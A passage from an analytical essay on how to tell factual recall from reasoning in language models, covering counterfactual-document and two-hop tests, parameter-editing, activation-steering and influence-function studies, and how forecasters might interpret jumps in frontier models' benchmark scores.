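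The shortcut rate detects cases where a memorised answer overrides the document, but it misses cases where a model recalls the right answer to a question about the real text, because that answer is correct. Comparing paired questions puts a rough limit on how often this happens. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a real question correctly, it got the invented versions wrong only 5.5% of the time. At least for this model, about 94% of the right answers didn't depend on knowing the subject.

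This is good evidence that current models can reason from a document instead of reciting what they remember about it. But it shows little about closed-book exams, where models have to rely more on recall because no document supplies the facts.

Thinking raised the models' accuracy but didn't make them less sensitive to whether the text was familiar. OLMo 3 7B Think, which has reasoning training, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on real reasoning questions and 12.6 points on invented ones. GPT-OSS 20B scored higher at medium effort than at low effort on both kinds of text, but the gap between its scores on real and invented text didn't shrink.

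Two further results suggest that memory alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. For OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training data is public, the researchers found no clear relationship between how common a document's names were in that data and how much accuracy fell when the names changed. If repeated exposure to a subject had helped, documents full of common names should have lost the most. Most models also did slightly worse with half to four fifths of the names and numbers replaced than with all of them replaced, though the differences are too small to be sure of. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% with 80% replaced and 92.3% with everything replaced. This may be because a partly real text conflicts with what the model learned in training.

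*MemoReason*'s main strength is that it pairs each invented question with a real one. Some earlier studies compared invented documents with a separate set of real ones, so a difference in results could have arisen just because one set was harder.

### Asking for combinations that no text states

Researchers call a question *two-hop* when answering it requires one fact to find another. An example is "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A large model has probably stored both facts, but few documents, if any, connect Tesla with radon.

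With thinking on, the model can write down "86" and then recall the element with that number. Researchers turn thinking off and ask for the answer immediately to test whether the model can infer it without writing anything down. A model that only recalls stored answers should fail, so one that does better than guessing must be combining the facts inside the network.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without inferring the answer. Asked who married the singer of "Imagine", it could answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon, because many texts mention Ono and the song together. Easily guessed answers can also be correct without inference. A wrong answer may reflect a missing fact rather than a failure to combine facts, so researchers need to check that the model knows each fact separately.

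Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided these problems in 2024 by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that could form a chain, such as whom a person married and where the spouse was born. With thinking, the models could identify where the first person's spouse was born. Without thinking, they did no better than chance if they had learned the two facts from separate documents, which the researchers called the *two-hop curse*. They succeeded without thinking when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

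The curse is narrower than its name suggests. In a later version of the work, models could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew, without writing out intermediate steps. They were therefore capable of this kind of inference, so the failure had something to do with how they had learned the invented facts.

One possible explanation is the order of the layers. To answer the radon question in a single pass, a model has to find Tesla's age early enough for later layers to look up the element. If the model stores the second fact only in early layers, it finds the age too late to use it. A large model may store a fact in more places, or in more useful ones, when the fact appears many times in pretraining. The looped models in the previous section run the same layers again, which could be one reason they learned to combine facts from fewer examples.

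Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested newer models on real facts in January 2026. He built a set of questions like the one about radon and tried to exclude those that models could answer by association. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

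GPT-4's score on three facts may be little better than guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores are far too high to come from guessing. The improvement may not come from size alone, since Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

Models also seem to be limited in how many facts they can chain in this way. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions was 57% of its accuracy on two-fact questions. All the models were at or near chance on four-fact questions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro would have answered about 19% of them correctly if its accuracy had fallen by the same proportion again. A model with a fixed number of layers may run out of them before it reaches the end of a longer chain.

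Greenblatt had also measured how well models do mathematics without written steps, expressing the result as the time a person would need. In December 2025 he estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the competition problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. The length of problems that models could solve at that success rate had roughly doubled every nine months. Some of the problems or their answers may have been in the training data, so these results are weaker evidence of inference than results on questions that combine unrelated facts.

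Repeating the question, or adding meaningless filler after it, improved the strongest models' results on both kinds of test. We can't tell from this gain whether a model is recalling the answer or doing hidden reasoning. Filler gives a model more computation but no new information, and *Thinking to Recall* found that it also improved simple factual recall.

A model may therefore still have inferred an answer that it gave without thinking. For a model like Gemini 3 Pro, the score with thinking off can include inferences made in a single pass, and the gain from thinking can include facts that thinking helped the model recall. Researchers sometimes use the score to measure recall and the gain to measure reasoning, but neither is a reliable measure. To confirm that a particular answer involved an intermediate step, researchers have to look for that step inside the model.

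### Sorting questions by type

All these methods require new questions or extra runs. It takes less work to label each question in an existing exam as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning and report the two scores separately.

Humanity's Last Exam did this for HLE-Diamond. In closed-book runs by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the reasoning half. Both did worse on the knowledge half, but Opus 5.5 led there by 8 points, so its overall lead comes entirely from knowledge. With 500 questions in each half, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

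We can't conclude that both models reason better than they recall, because nobody has matched the two halves for difficulty. A test-maker can make knowledge questions as hard as they like by choosing more obscure facts. Comparing different models on the same half avoids this problem.

Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't read images only the text of these questions, but still grades them on all 1,000. If one half has more images than the other, such a model will look weaker on that half for reasons unrelated to knowledge or reasoning.

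Thapa, Wu and colleagues sorted medical questions similarly in *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). They used a small language model to label the questions in 11 medical and biomedical test sets, and found that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning. A model can therefore do well on these tests mostly by knowing medicine. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning ones.

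That is the opposite of the pattern on HLE-Diamond, where the leading models do better on reasoning. Both the models and the questions are very different. Medical exams test facts that every doctor should know, whereas Humanity's Last Exam includes facts that few specialists know. The medical reasoning questions may also require more knowledge than the knowledge questions do, since a diagnosis can depend on knowing several diseases and their symptoms.

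The labels in the medical study matched expert judgement about 81% of the time, which the researchers report is comparable to human performance. We can estimate how much such errors matter. Suppose an exam has equal numbers of each type, and a share *e* of each type has the wrong label. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how hard the questions are, then

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

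With *e* = 0.19, the measured gap is 62% of the true one, so a model that scored 32 points higher on one type of question would appear to score only 20 points higher. Random labelling errors therefore shrink the measured difference between knowledge and reasoning but don't create one. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because they can create a false difference. For example, if a labeller tends to mark hard questions as reasoning, a model will seem worse at reasoning than it is.

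Better labels would help only partly, because a label describes the question, not what the model did. The question about Tesla and radon looks like reasoning to any labeller, but a model that has seen it in a collection of quiz questions can recall the answer. A question may also need both a rare fact and several reasoning steps, so neither label fits.

Sorting questions by each model's results would avoid some of this. If a model fails a question closed-book but succeeds once it has the relevant fact, the question counts as a knowledge question for that model. If the model has every fact it needs and still fails, it counts as a reasoning question. The same question could then fall into different groups for different models, as it should if one has stored the fact and another hasn't.

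## Can recall and inference be told apart inside a model?

Even well-chosen test questions give only indirect evidence of how a model reached an answer. Researchers with access to the model itself can also examine its parameters, its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and the documents it learned from. Looking for patterns in these can reveal correlations, but researchers get evidence of cause when they change something, such as deleting some parameters, and an ability gets worse.

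The evidence so far suggests that recall and reasoning depend on partly different structures. Surprisingly, though, arithmetic behaves like recall of rare facts, while recall of very common facts behaves more like a general skill.

### Deleting the parameters that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted a model's parameters by *loss curvature*. The loss has high curvature in a direction if nudging the parameters slightly that way quickly makes the model's predictions worse, and is flat if the predictions barely change.

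Earlier research linked memorisation to high curvature, because a model that has memorised a passage word for word easily loses it when its parameters change. Merullo and colleagues pointed out that the link reverses when we average over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 5 for every passage. Their averages are 0.1 and 5. Averaging therefore makes a direction used for a single memorised passage look flatter than one used for nearly all texts.

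They measured these averages by running about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They then rewrote the matrices (grids of parameters) in its feed-forward steps as sums of simple components:

*W* = Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>, where component *ij* has a curvature of about *λ*<sub>i</sub> × *μ*<sub>j</sub>

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is a pattern in the matrix's inputs and *μ*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly it occurs on average. *u*<sub>i</sub> is a pattern in the outputs and *λ*<sub>i</sub> is how sensitive the loss is to it. *C*<sub>ij</sub> is how much the matrix uses that pair of patterns. In three of the model's later layers, the team kept components in order of curvature, highest first, until they accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

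The curvature edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which used examples of memorised passages to learn which parameters to remove, did almost as well on similar passages (6.0%), but the model could still continue 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by about 20%.

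An experiment on image classifiers gives the clearest evidence that the edit removes memorisation, because the researchers controlled what the model had to memorise. They gave 10% of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the model gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose.

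In the language model, the effects on other abilities varied widely.

| Type of task | Share of original score kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The team deleted the components and then measured the effect, so this is causal evidence that they help with recall and arithmetic. It doesn't show a clean separation, because the model kept roughly three quarters or more of its closed-book scores. The percentages also understate the loss on some tests, because they include points a model could get by guessing. On a true-or-false test, a model that fell from 60% to 57% would keep 95% of its score but lose 30% of its lead over guessing.

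### Why arithmetic behaves like recall

Arithmetic declined more than factual recall, although it has rules and we might expect it to survive as well as logic does. The MMLU-Pro mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score hardly changed.

The edit can damage a model's arithmetic while leaving its method for solving a problem intact. In one school problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

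Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that little other text uses. Such machinery would look flat on average even though it follows a general rule. Arithmetic may also be fragile because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, whereas a slightly damaged model can still pick the right option in a logic question.

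The results for facts suggest that curvature separates common structures from rare ones, which isn't quite the same as separating reasoning from recall. The edit barely affected facts of the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. Accuracy on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies, fell 78% from its original level. (The ordering by frequency is rough and comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.) A fact that appears in thousands of documents may be stored in components that the model uses for many texts, just as a general skill is.

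Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train smaller models that specialise in reasoning. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they edited a model that had already learned from all the facts. Removing a component after training doesn't show that the model could have learned to reason without it. They also warn that memorised text may come back with further training.

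### Is there a single direction for reasoning?

Activations can show what a model is doing with a particular question. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the vector that each layer computes for the last token of a question, just before the model starts to answer. They averaged these vectors over questions that need reasoning and over questions that need memory, and subtracted:

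*r* = average vector for reasoning questions − average vector for memory questions

The reasoning questions included school arithmetic, and the memory questions included PopQA's trivia. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and they split the questions at 0.5.

In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a question's position along *r* separated the two groups across subjects and in English and Chinese. This position also had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

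To test whether the direction matters, the team changed the activations as the model ran:

new vector = old vector + *α* × *r*

They used a positive *α* for reasoning questions and a negative *α* for memory questions, and tuned the size of *α* on a separate set. The table shows percent accuracy before and after.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory half | PopQA (facts) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
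|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

This shows that moving along the direction affects the answers. I'm less convinced that it switches a model between recall and reasoning. Scores on PopQA, the closest of these tests to pure recall, rose by only 1.3 points on average, and scores on GSM8K rose by 1.9 points. The large gains, averaging nearly 8 points, came on the two halves of MMLU-Pro, a mixed multiple-choice exam. Perhaps some of that gain came from the change helping these base models handle the exam's format.

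Hong and colleagues also tried the intervention on GSM-Symbolic, which alters the names and numbers in GSM8K's school problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a slight push improved scores on the originals a little. They infer that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and could answer them partly from memory. This fits the idea of two modes better than the table does, though they did not check the training data directly.

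Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had got wrong and whose position along *r* disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. The intervention raised accuracy on these from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could not have fallen below 0%, and almost any change to the model's activations might have corrected some answers.

### Does the direction survive reasoning training?

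If reinforcement learning changes how a model represents a problem, a direction measured beforehand may be out of date afterwards. This matters for DiRL, a training method that measures such a direction once and uses it throughout reinforcement learning.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays fixed in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. In the base model, a single direction separated the two sets with 99.75% accuracy, matching a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in each vector.

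Nabi then repeated the measurement on a public version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A new direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.45 across the layers, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees.

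The two directions are still related, since random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.03. Nabi fitted a new direction to the trained model instead of testing the old one on it, so we don't know how badly the old one would have performed. The study gives good reason to measure the direction again after training, but it doesn't show that DiRL fails.

In a control from the same study, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the questions sorted them with 96% accuracy. Mathematics problems and trivia use different vocabulary, so a direction that separates them inside the model may represent the topic rather than the kind of thinking required. Nabi made no intervention that could settle this, and tested only one small model and one trained version of it.

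### What the layers show before and during an answer

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of recall and reasoning in the layers of unmodified models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they measured *attention entropy*, which is higher when the model spreads its attention over more tokens. They also measured *activation sparsity*, the share of values in a vector that are close to zero.

Sparsity in the lowest layers differed noticeably across the 24 benchmarks. But when every question ended with the same word, "Answer:", the differences shrank and the benchmarks' order changed greatly (rank correlation 0.37 with the original). With or without the added word, sparsity didn't differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Without this control, readers could easily have mistaken the effect of how a question ends for a sign of how the model works out the answer.

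A different measurement did separate the two kinds of task. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right option in a multiple-choice question from a model's activations before the model had written anything. They did this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. On SciQ and BioMixQA, which mostly test knowledge, the classifier became more accurate in the middle and later layers. On the reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA, its accuracy stayed close to that of always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen, where it was somewhat higher.

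We would expect this if a model can recall a fact in one pass but has to write out steps to solve a harder problem. It could also mean that these models are just worse at LogiQA and MathQA, since no classifier can find an answer that the model hasn't worked out. The contrast is also uneven. In Qwen, the classifier beat the simple guess by 69 points on SciQ but by only 22 on BioMixQA, close to the 18 on LogiQA.

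The clearest signal during generation was related to whether the answer was right. In Qwen, attention entropy varied more during wrong answers than right ones on one knowledge benchmark and two reasoning benchmarks. This might help detect errors, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled or inferred its answer.

Wang and colleagues did not alter these internal values, and they describe their findings as associations. A causal test could change the model's internal representation of Tesla's age in the radon question and check whether the model then named a different element.

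They also compared the scores of 16 models. Within a family, larger models scored higher on knowledge fairly consistently, while reasoning improved less consistently. Asking the models to write out their steps raised the average reasoning score in 14 of the 16 but the knowledge score in only 9, and the change in knowledge wasn't statistically significant. *Thinking to Recall* found a stronger effect on knowledge, possibly because many of these 16 models had no reasoning training and so had never learned to use written steps for recall.

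Written steps didn't stop the models from relying on the answer options. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy on SciQ fell sharply for all six models they tested. Adding the same phrase as an extra wrong option made little difference. The models seem to have recognised a familiar answer in the list, though some may also have tended to avoid "none of the above".

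Most of these studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning differs inside larger ones. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters by counting the dimensions needed to describe their activations during written reasoning. The count fell from 501 to 274 for legal problems but stayed at 501 for mathematics. This is weak evidence that size changes how reasoning is organised, because the repeated 501 may mean that the measure had reached its ceiling and the two models come from different Llama releases.

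### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Researchers with the training data can ask which documents made a model give a particular answer. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining:

influence ≈ *g*<sub>answer</sub> · *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>document</sub>

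Here *g*<sub>document</sub> is the change in the parameters that would make the document more probable, and *g*<sub>answer</sub> is the change that would make the answer more probable. If the two changes are similar, learning from the document probably helped the model give the answer. *H* is the curvature of the loss, which researchers approximate much as Merullo and colleagues did.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method for the first large comparison of factual recall and reasoning, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics problems. The problems covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

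Factual answers depended on specific documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

The models' answers to mathematics questions depended more on documents that show a method. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such link. The link also mostly disappeared when Ruis and colleagues tried questions that looked similar to the slope problems but needed no reasoning. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

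For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues' document sample contained the answer to at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but those documents weren't among the most influential. If the smaller model had been reciting memorised sums, those documents should have ranked higher. Arithmetic may therefore depend on a narrow mechanism that a model learns from many worked examples, which would explain why Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged it so badly. But the evidence comes from different models, and Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, so influence on the digits alone could differ.

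Ruis and colleagues point out that if a model solves equations by recalling a few rare documents, their sample of 2.5 billion tokens might contain none of them. They think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, especially as the documents they found were so relevant.

### Do influence functions find the right documents?

Ruis and colleagues tested the method directly once, on a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data. Removing the documents the method ranked as influential and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning data but doesn't test it on pretraining data, from which models learn most facts.

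In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained small GPT-2-style models twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that supported certain facts. For example, to remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. They then checked whether influence functions identified the deleted sentences.

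The method did poorly on facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 26% of the best version's top ten results mentioned both names, and most of the others mentioned just one. The method did much better on some rules of grammar, where up to 86% of the top results contained the relevant construction.

Recall and inference are hard to tell apart partly because even a question that looks like pure recall can involve some inference. Deleting the supporting sentences reduced the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could still choose many right answers from a list without them. It may have guessed from related facts or picked common answers, and the filter probably missed some sentences.

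These results weaken Ruis and colleagues' finding that the answers to mathematics problems were missing from the top documents, because the method can miss relevant documents for facts too. They don't explain the difference between facts and mathematics, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. The link between problems of the same type doesn't depend on finding an answer in any document. But Sindlinger and colleagues' models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and influence functions may work differently in larger models.

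### Why the methods don't reach the leading closed models

The public can send text to a closed model and read the reply, but editing parameters or changing activations requires a copy of the model. The companies that own closed models could run such experiments, but outsiders can run them only on open models. Open models usually come without their training text, which rules out influence functions.

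The computation required is another obstacle. Ranking all of a model's training documents for even one question takes about as much computation as pretraining did, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. A sample of the same size would be about 1/13,000 of the text that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on.

The results from small models may not carry over to V4 Pro either. The largest model in any of the causal experiments on recall and reasoning had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of V4 Pro's total. V4 Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model, so an expert that holds a general skill but handles few tokens could have low curvature when averaged over all text. An edit like Merullo and colleagues' might then delete the skill along with the memorised text.

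The leading models also write thousands of tokens of thinking before they answer. Hong and colleagues mostly studied problems with short answers, and they leave open whether their direction affects longer reasoning. In a long solution, a model may recall a theorem, apply it and then recall a constant, so a single measurement taken before the first word can't show which steps came from memory.

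## How should a forecaster read a jump in a very large model's scores?

Outsiders can't edit a leading closed model's parameters or trace its answers to training documents, so forecasters mostly have to go by its scores. When a new model does much better than the last one, its developer has usually changed several things at once. The table lists six possible causes and what we would expect to see if each were the main one.

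| Main cause | Obscure facts, closed-book | Newly written puzzles | Thinking on and off | Smaller models in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Large gain, especially on rare facts | Some gain | Gain in both settings | No gain unless they grow too |
| More or better data | Gain on subjects the new data covers | Gain if the data teaches methods | Gain in both settings | Gain if they train on the same data |
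| Reasoning training | Small gain, from better recall | Large gain | Gain mostly with thinking on | Gain if they get the same training |
| Retrieval | No gain, but a large one with search on | Little gain | Gain in both settings if search is on | Similar gain if they can search |
| Contamination | Gain only on leaked questions | No gain | Gain in both settings | Probably a smaller gain on the same questions |
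| Fewer refusals | More right answers and more wrong ones | Little change | Gain in whichever setting used to refuse more | No gain unless they refuse less too |

The effects of more parameters and better data are the hardest to separate, because both improve closed-book recall with thinking off. Comparing the large model with a smaller one in the same family can help, since the two usually train on much the same text. If the large model gains 15 points on obscure facts and the small one gains 12, better data probably caused most of the improvement. If the small one gains nothing, size is the more likely cause, although a small model with no capacity left for more facts might not benefit from better data either.

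Several causes can also act together. In DeepSeek's V4 models, thinking added 12 points on SimpleQA Verified and the larger size added 23, so a 10-point gain with thinking on could come from either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared. But developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written thinking within the same few months, so the timing can't show which mattered most. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. It was based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

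### The Claude Fable 5 series

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of any model in the Claude Fable 5 series. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the same is true of the 5.2 versions. Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A difference between a Fable score and the matching Mythos score therefore can't be due to size.

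The evidence about recall concerns Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy, 68%, on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test of hard facts. Claude Opus 5.5's best score is 66%, but Artificial Analysis obtained the two scores at different effort settings. At the setting where Opus scored 66%, Fable 5.1 scored 67%, and a one-point gap on 3,000 questions could easily be due to chance.

Guessing could also account for Fable's two-point lead in correct answers. Opus 5.5 has the higher net score, 48 against 46, which implies that it got at most about 18% of the questions wrong, compared with about 22% for Fable. So Fable gave a clearly right or wrong answer to about 90% of the questions, and Opus to at most about 84%. If Fable got a third of those extra answers right, that would produce its whole lead.

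Retrieval can't explain the scores, because the test is closed-book. Contamination is unlikely to explain much either. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points, though individual models could still be contaminated.

Some of Fable's answers may also have come from another model. Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request to a weaker fallback model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that even professional testers of Fable 5 couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback", so the same problem may affect them to some degree.

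The clearest comparison available for reasoning is for the original Fable 5. The Decoder reported that at its launch in 2026, it solved 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. That lead is much bigger than Fable 5.1's on facts, but it is for an earlier version against older rivals, so we can't conclude from the two results that the series improved more at reasoning than at recall.

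Scores for a single version are more useful. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, but Opus led by 8 points on the knowledge half. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A model can evidently score close to perfect on very hard mathematics without leading on factual knowledge.

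Fable 5.1's accuracy shows that it recalls many obscure facts, which requires a large number of parameters. It doesn't show how large the model is (Li's estimate for Fable 5 runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters) or that its size explains its reasoning. If Fable is much larger than Opus 5.5, as many observers assume, a lead of one or two points on facts is surprisingly small, since doubling a model's size adds about five points on Li's test. Opus may have had better training data, or the two may be closer in size than people think.

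A forecaster also needs to know whether a jump will happen again. A single increase in size can raise scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, graphed Anthropic's capability index, and dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on LessWrong. dprkay found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. But the graph doesn't name the unreleased models, so dprkay had to guess which of them was a Mythos.

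### Running costs and catching up

If extra parameters caused a jump, the model will need a lot of memory, because a server has to hold every parameter. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, as Willison notes in *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*. At the same precision, a trillion parameters would take up 2 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts this to 500 gigabytes, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments it also reduced the number of facts a model could hold.

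Speed depends more on the active parameters. When a model serves one user at a time, reading parameters from memory usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic, so

time per token ≈ size of the active parameters in bytes / memory bandwidth

DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, or 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A MacBook M2 reads about 100 gigabytes a second, so it could read them in 65 milliseconds, fast enough for comfortable use. But it would also have to hold all 285 billion parameters, about 142 gigabytes, far more than its memory can fit. In a mixture-of-experts model, storing more facts mainly takes more memory and adds little computation per token.

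Reasoning training doesn't change the parameter count, but it makes the model generate more text per question. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of thinking before a 200-token answer generates about 50 times as much text as one that answers immediately. Better data doesn't increase the computation needed to run the model. Retrieval does, because the system has to search and the model has to read the results. Answering more questions instead of refusing takes almost no extra computation, but users have to catch more wrong answers.

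Small models should catch up much sooner on reasoning than on obscure facts. In Li's data, a model ten times larger scores about 16 points higher on the fact test. Scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, so a small model would take about ten years to gain 16 points, or four years at the top of the rate's confidence interval. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose by about 2 points a month, so the same gain would take eight months. The ten-year figure is not a literal forecast, since Li's data cover less than three years, but the difference between the two tests is very large.

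DeepSeek's models show the same contrast. V4.1 Flash matched V4 Pro on mathematics with about a third of the parameters, but its base model was 13 points behind on SimpleQA Verified. Small models have also caught up on tests that mix reasoning with widely known facts. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, while a Gemma model 58 times smaller scored about 65% (Goedecke, *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*).

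Developers of open-weight models can also catch up on factual recall by building bigger models, and Kimi K3 already has 2.8 trillion parameters. If Fable's recall comes mostly from size, an open-weight model could match it once a developer has enough chips. But a model as big as Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Companies could run it on their own servers, but getting the same recall on a laptop would require a new way of storing facts.

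The cause of a jump also determines what would limit the next one. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text takes about ten times the computation, and running it takes more memory, so chips are the main constraint. Gains from data depend on finding new text or filtering the old text better. Reasoning training needs problems with checkable answers and enough computation to attempt them many times. Gains from refusing fewer questions end once the model answers them all, and gains from contamination don't carry over to new questions.

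### Evidence from pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed measurements of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that a base model's ability to predict text is central to understanding progress in AI. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of private OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training.

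*Log-perplexity* is another name for the average loss per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Lower is better: with natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 1.39 if it gave it 25%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

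The slow period is especially useful for judging reasoning training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

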